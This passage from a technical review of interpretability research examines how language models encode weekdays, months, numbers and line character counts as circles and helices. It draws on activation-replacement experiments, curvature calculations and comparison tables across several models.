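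A position between Monday and Wednesday might instead reflect uncertainty about which day is correct. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying how much more likely one day was than the other. As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre but stayed near one day's spoke or the other's. For pairs of days two apart, the average of the two centroids would be a full day from either spoke, but the activations were only about 0.2 days from the nearest one. For neighbouring days, the clusters were too close together to separate cleanly.

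The researchers collected 49,678 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. The activations seemed to fill the gaps between days on the ring, and the typical scatter within each day was 0.65 times the ring's radius. The researchers then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23 times the radius, and seven separate clusters appeared. Most of the scatter had come from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together without rotating them around the ring.

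Each excerpt in this test ended in the name of a day, so the test could not find intermediate values for other words. Engels and colleagues found such values in Mistral, where "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

### Which measurements survive

Even if the model has only seven weekday states, we can measure their positions. Menger curvature and the distance ratio along straight segments use only those positions, so they are valid whether or not the model represents anything between the days. But if there are no activations between Monday and Tuesday, a tangent or curvature computed there is a property of the spline, not of the model.

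The evidence that the model fills the arcs is mixed. Engels and colleagues plotted Mistral's layer-30 activations for phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and found that the early phrases lay closer to the previous day and the late ones closer to the next. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts in Llama, but the rainy-weather control makes it doubtful that the shifts represent time. "Weekend" and "winter" are better examples because they are meaningful intermediate values, but they don't show that the path between days or months is an arc. On the unit circle, the midpoint between Saturday and Sunday has radius 1 on the arc and 0.90 on the straight line, so distinguishing the two requires measuring the radius accurately.

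Wurgaft and colleagues found that the output changed smoothly when they steered along the ring, but this result depends on the layer. They edited the last token at layer 28, with only a few layers left to process the change. Gupta and colleagues used the same questions but edited the weekday token at layer 2, and the output again changed in steps. Each additional layer can push an intermediate activation further towards one day or the other. A smooth response to an edit near the output is therefore weak evidence for a continuous representation, though a stepped response to an edit at layer 2 does not rule one out in later layers.

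The case for a continuous curve is stronger for months, because calendar dates provide points between them. Karkada and colleagues trained word embeddings with each date, such as "January 1", treated as a single word. The 365 dates formed a closed loop similar to the one their theory predicted. This is direct evidence of intermediate positions, but only in a word-embedding model. The equivalent test in a language model would check whether activations for dates late in January are closer to the activation for February than those for dates early in January.

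### A circle that Llama does not add with

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. A model with a circle of months could instead rotate August by half a turn.

The researchers swapped small subspaces of the activations between prompts to find which parts determine the answer. At the last token, they could replace the starting month and the number of months to add separately until layer 18. After that layer's feed-forward block, they could replace the answer instead, so the addition takes place in that block. They found a circle for the starting month at the month's own token throughout the network. But at the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

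They then swapped activations between month questions and ordinary sums. Copying the activations in the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. Conversely, copying them from the August question into a sum made the model write 14. Swaps in this direction gave the predicted sum more than 60 per cent of the time, including cases where the model wrote 114. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although the answer to both is March and the two sums would be the same point on a circle of months.

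The model's mistakes fit this explanation. A rotation would treat the step from December to January like any other, but the model was less accurate when the answer wrapped round to a new year. When it added up to 24 months, its accuracy was 100 per cent for sums of 12 or less and 55 per cent for sums that wrapped. For weekdays, the figures were 95 and 65 per cent.

These results are compatible with the edits by Engels and colleagues, which changed the starting month at its own token in early layers. Later layers can read the starting month from the circle, then convert it to a number before adding. This requires twelve distinguishable positions but doesn't use the arcs between them. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, so other models may rotate the circle.

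## Numbers and character counts as test cases

The days of the week and the months give researchers only seven and twelve points for judging a curve. Numbers and character counts each have a hundred or more values, and language models represent both along curves that bend through many dimensions.

### A line and four circles

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies how GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers between 0 and 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of the 10,000 possible sums right. In GPT-J, the first principal component of the activations for 0 to 99 rose roughly linearly. A Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different periods, also showed peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100 because its wave was large and we write numbers in base 10.

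They modelled the activation for a number a as a matrix C times the list

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first entry traces a line, and each cosine and sine pair traces a circle. A line and one circle make an ordinary helix, so the researchers call the whole shape a generalised helix. They reduced the activations to 100 principal components and found C by linear regression.

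To judge the fit, they gave the model a sum a′ + b, replaced the activation at a′ with the fitted activation for a, and measured how much the score of the answer a + b rose. The table shows the largest average rise at any layer of GPT-J, for addition and five other tasks. The helix, the principal components and the polynomial each use nine terms.

| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
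|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix restores 86 per cent of the effect of the real activation, compared with 74 per cent for nine principal components. Nine principal components capture as much variance as any nine directions can, so the helix must capture less variance but more of what the model uses to add. The circles do nearly as well without the line, probably because a circle of period 100 already gives every number from 0 to 99 its own position. The polynomial does badly because a curve of degree nine can't oscillate ten times between 0 and 99. The helix does worse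 than the principal components on three of the other tasks, so the activations contain structure that the helix misses.

The result also passed several of the controls described earlier. A helix fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers still beat the principal components on the remaining 20 per cent, while a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect. Removing the helix directions hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation. However, the shape does not extend past 99. The first principal component jumps at 100, so a path from 90 to 110 would include a break.

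### Why addition suits circles

On a circle, adding b to a means turning by the angle that represents b. With ω = 2π/T, the new coordinates follow from the old ones by

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb,
sin ω(a + b) = sin ωa cos ωb + cos ωa sin ωb.

Each circle gives the sum's remainder after division by its period. The circle of period 10 therefore gives the last digit.

Adding numbers by their positions on a line requires great precision. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations with an R² of 0.997, but adding positions along it gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time. If the R² refers to the numbers themselves, the typical error in each position is about 1.6. Adding two positions gives a typical error of about 2.2, and the sum falls within one half of the right answer, close enough to round to it, only 18 per cent of the time. If a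 circle supplies the last digit, the line only has to be right to within 5, which happens 97 per cent of the time.

The pattern of GPT-J's mistakes is consistent with this division of roles. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 46 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 28 per cent, so the last digit was usually right.

When GPT-J adds a and b, attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last token, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers use it to produce the answer. At some layers, a nine-term helix in a + b matched the last token's activation better than 27 principal components. The researchers could not find where the model multiplies the sines and cosines, so that step is still a hypothesis. The evidence for a helix for a + b was weaker in Llama.

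### How sharply a helix bends

The curvature of a generalised helix follows from its coordinates. Assume that the line and the circles lie in perpendicular directions, with slope c for the line and radius r and frequency ω = 2π/T for each circle:

x(a) = (ca, r₁ cos ω₁a, r₁ sin ω₁a, r₂ cos ω₂a, r₂ sin ω₂a, …).

Differentiating once gives the velocity, whose squared length is

v² = c² + Σ r²ω².

Differentiating again removes the linear term and leaves an acceleration of length √(Σ r²ω⁴). The speed v is constant, so the acceleration is perpendicular to the velocity and only turns it. Dividing the acceleration by v gives the turn per unit of a, and dividing by v again gives the turn per unit of length:

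curvature = √(Σ r²ω⁴) / (c² + Σ r²ω²).

The path between two numbers n apart has length nv, and the squared straight-line distance between them is

c²n² + Σ 4r² sin²(ωn/2).

For one circle of radius 1 and period 10, with c = 0.1, ω² = 0.395, v² = 0.405 and the curvature is 0.395/0.405 ≈ 0.98. Over one period, the path has length 6.36, but the circular component returns to its starting point, so the straight-line distance is only 1 and the distance ratio is about 6.4. The ratio is 1.54 over half a period and 3.8 over one and a half periods, so it oscillates as the numbers move apart.

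Flattening the slope can make the ratio over one period arbitrarily large, while the curvature never exceeds 1. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. For example, adding a second circle of radius 1 and period 5 lowers the curvature to 0.82 but raises the ratio over ten numbers to 14.1. In GPT-J, the direction of the period-100 sine overlaps with that of the line, so an exact calculation would need the measured angles between the columns of C.

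### Paths that the integers do not determine

The formulas treat a as continuous, but the researchers measured activations only at integers. How much this matters depends on how far each circle turns between consecutive integers.

| Period | Turn per integer | Arc length / straight segment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6° | 1.00 |
| 10 | 36° | 1.02 |
| 5 | 72° | 1.07 |
| 2 | 180° | 1.57 |

With a period of 10, a path could also pass through the same points by turning 324 degrees backwards at each step, but the shorter way round is the natural choice. With a period of 2, even and odd numbers sit on opposite sides of the circle, so both ways round are equally long. The sine of πa is zero at every integer, so the data contain only two points on one axis. A circle, an ellipse and a straight line all fit these two points equally well.

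A small period-2 component can still dominate the calculated curvature, because the formula multiplies its squared radius by ω⁴. Adding a period-2 component with radius 0.2, and so 4 per cent of the variance of the main circle, to the helix above raises the calculated curvature from 0.98 to 2.5. Menger curvature is then 1.6 for three consecutive integers but 0.97 for three consecutive even numbers, because the period-2 component is the same for all even numbers. A researcher who finds such a difference can attribute the extra bending to the contrast between odd and even numbers.

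### Periodic signals without usable circles

A peak in the Fourier transform is weaker evidence than the replacement experiments. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including a plain count of how often each number appears in the training text. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the larger signal at period 10, but a linear classifier for a number's last digit scored about 0 on the LSTM's embeddings and 85 on the transformer's, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

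The Fourier signal depends only on how far apart the average representations of the ten last digits are. In the LSTM, the representations of numbers with the same last digit were so scattered in the directions separating those averages that the groups overlapped.

The periods come from the way people write numbers. When Fu and colleagues trained models on addition in base 15, linear classifiers could recover remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15.

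The periodic code also appears outside arithmetic. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, tested six models on numbers in ordinary text, such as times, recipes and medical measurements. Probes built from sine waves usually identified the exact number more than 90 per cent of the time, including numbers the probes hadn't been trained on. In a small Llama model, a probe trained on one middle layer also worked on the others.

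### Compressed number lines

Other researchers describe a number line on which large numbers are closer together than small ones. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) compared the distances between activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the layers of Llama 3 8B where the pattern was clearest, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variation in distance, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14 to 32 per cent.

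Compression concerns how values are spaced along a path, but bending can look like compression because straight-line distance grows more and more slowly as a path curves. Comparing equal numerical steps at different sizes, such as 10 to 11 and 90 to 91, would help to distinguish the two. These steps have the same length on an evenly wound helix, while on a logarithmic line the step from 10 to 11 is nearly nine times as long as the step from 90 to 91.

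The choice of numbers also affects what a study can find. Sixteen of Cacioli's 26 numbers are multiples of ten, which all share one position on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10. The design is therefore well suited to detecting a slow trend but can barely detect those circles, so its results do not conflict with the helix.

The logarithmic pattern was weakest in early layers, but the magnitude direction had a larger relative effect on the model's comparisons there. Moving an activation along that direction affected comparisons 4.1 times as much as moving it in a random direction. In later layers, where the pattern was strongest, the factor was 1.2.

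In earlier work, *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) projected activations onto one principal component and measured the gaps between groups of numbers near successive powers of ten. Even spacing would make each gap ten times the previous one, while logarithmic spacing would make the gaps equal. The factor by which the gaps changed ranged from 0.54 to 1.33 across six models, so the spacing was strongly compressed in all of them, although Llama 3.1 8B barely kept the numbers in order.

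Part of the compression may come from the number of tokens. In Pythia 2.8B, random letter sequences with matching token counts gave a factor of 0.53, almost the same as the 0.54 for numbers. The factor also depends on the projection. When AlQuabeh and colleagues used a method for finding directions related to the number's value, the factor for Mistral 7B rose from about 1 to about 15, with a large uncertainty.

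### Counting characters in a line

Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next line break, a language model has to track how many characters the current line contains, even though it receives tokens rather than characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose wrapped to widths from 15 to 150 characters.

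When the layer-2 activations were averaged for each character count from 1 to 150, six principal components contained 95 per cent of the variance of the averages. The averages formed a twisting curve that resembled a helix in the first three components. A linear probe could still predict the count with an R² of 0.985, as linear probes can on any helix.

Two interventions showed that the model uses this subspace. Removing it from one early layer greatly increased the model's prediction error where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. The researchers then took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, subtracted the average activation for that count and added the average for another count. Doing this within only the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

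A curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. If the count i and the width k are positions on a circle, the dot product that an attention head computes is proportional to cos(ω(i − k)), which peaks when i = k. On a straight line, it would be proportional to i × k, which has no such peak. In Haiku, some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that the dot product peaks slightly before the end of the line. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters remain.

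*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports a similar arrangement in Llama 3.1 70B. Three attention heads compare the current position with a target length, for example when the model repeats strings of equal length. Both quantities lie on curves, and each position is most similar to the matching length. The paper measures these curves in queries and keys. As explained earlier, the shape of such curves can differ between equivalent sets of weights, so the match between positions and lengths is stronger evidence than the curves' exact shape.

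### Why the curve ripples

As two character counts move further apart, the similarity between their representations in Haiku drops below zero, then becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues argue that such ripples are the best way to fit many distinguishable values into few dimensions.

Twelve values on a cycle are enough to follow the argument. Suppose each value should have similarity 1 with itself, 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with all the others. Every row of the 12 × 12 similarity matrix is a shifted copy of the first, so its eigenvectors are waves, as they were for the months. The wave that completes k turns around the cycle has the eigenvalue

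λ_k = 1 + cos(2πk/12),

which is 2, 1.87, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.13 and 0 for k = 0 to 6. The waves for k = 1 to 5 each need two dimensions, so an exact match takes eleven. With fewer dimensions, keeping the largest eigenvalues gives the smallest possible squared error. Three dimensions keep k = 0 and 1, and the similarity of values d apart becomes

(2 + 3.73 cos(30°d)) / 12.

Five dimensions also keep k = 2, which adds 3 cos(60°d)/12. The table shows the results after rescaling each vector to length 1.

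| Dimensions | d = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.02 | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In three dimensions the values form a plain circle, and the distance between neighbours is only 0.42. In five dimensions that distance is 0.68, which makes neighbours easier to distinguish, but the similarity between values dips below zero and rises again as they get further apart. The extra bending also makes the path along the curve longer relative to the straight-line distance. For values six apart, the ratio of the two is 1.55 in three dimensions, 3.1 in five and 4.2 in eleven.

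This calculation shows that ripples minimise squared error if the target is this pattern of similarity, but not that training sets that target. Gurnee and colleagues also got ripples by simulating 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its neighbours and repelled all the others. They found that sine and cosine waves explained at most 10 per cent less of the variance in Haiku's curve than the same number of principal components. The similarity peaks became narrower over the first few layers, so the curve bends more as the model's estimate of the count becomes more precise.

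The ripples in Haiku appear in the similarities between the average activations as well as in the principal components. Wavy principal components alone would be weak evidence, because PCA produces arches from almost any slowly changing sequence.

### Replications in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the analysis in seven models, with all text wrapped to 150 characters.

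| Model | Best layer | R² of linear probe | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |

GPT-2 had the weakest probe and the least compact curve, and models in its family predicted fewer than 20 per cent of line breaks. Size alone does not explain the difference, because Pythia 410M predicted 64 per cent and is much smaller than the largest GPT-2.

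The stronger models needed only three components, compared with six for Haiku, but Haiku's texts had many line widths, while every line in the stronger models' texts had 150 characters. When the width is fixed, the characters used and the characters remaining always add up to the same total, so the averages cannot separate the two.

T-Tech also fitted a period of 155 characters per turn to the curve in Llama, which is close to the line width. This period may only reflect the range of counts. Based on the average turn per character, the curve goes about 290 degrees around its centre, compared with about 233 degrees for the arch that PCA produces from a long random walk. Repeating the fit with shorter lines would show whether the period changes with the line width.

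*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a smooth spiral in Gemma 3 4B only at layers 18 to 22, but the subspace had a stronger effect on line breaks in layers 0 to 5, where the curve looked like a compressed line.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether a cleaner helix would make Llama 3.1 8B better at breaking lines. An ideal helix explained 69 per cent of the variance of individual tokens in the three dimensions they measured. Removing the three main components sharply increased line-breaking errors, while removing three random dimensions had little effect. They then trained the model to match the ideal helix, without training on its outputs. This raised the variance explained to 93 per cent and reduced the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the task reduced it to 4.6.

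However, copying the improved helix coordinates into the original model only lowered the error to 12.9. Similarly, in month arithmetic, training the model towards ideal circles for the starting month and the number of months to add raised accuracy from 36 to 73 per cent, but copying those circles into the original model gave only 37 per cent. The training must have improved something besides the shape it targeted.

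Two studies followed these representations during training. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer to break lines at one width. The character-count curve emerged suddenly, when the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the subspace had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve formed. In Fu and colleagues' language models, the number circles developed gradually, perhaps because those models learned many tasks at once.

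### The two cases compared

| Measure | Numbers | Character counts |
|---|---|---|
| Distance ratio | 6.4 over ten numbers in the one-circle example; unclear with a period of 2 | 3.1 for opposite values in the five-dimensional example |
| Local PCA | The nearest points may be ten apart | The nearest points are neighbouring counts |
| Intrinsic and linear dimension | 1 and 8 in the fitted helix | 1 and 6 in Haiku, at 95% of variance |
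| Linear fit | R² of 0.997 in GPT-J | R² of 0.985 in Haiku |
| Replacing activations | The helix restores 86% of the effect on sums in GPT-J | Six dimensions are enough to move a line break in Haiku |

The number helix has a linear dimension of eight, not nine, because the period-2 sine is always zero.

Methods based on nearest neighbours work much better for character counts than for numbers. On a helix with c = 0.1 and circles of radius 1 with periods 5 and 10, 42 is 1.33 away from 43 but only 1.00 away from 52, which has the same last digit. A nearest-neighbour graph would link 42 to 52 and skip the winding path between them, and local PCA would mix numbers from different turns. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that distances between GPT-J's number activations rise and fall with a period of 10. A researcher studying numbers should therefore use their known order, and should repeat the measurement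 on every second number to remove the difference between odd and even.
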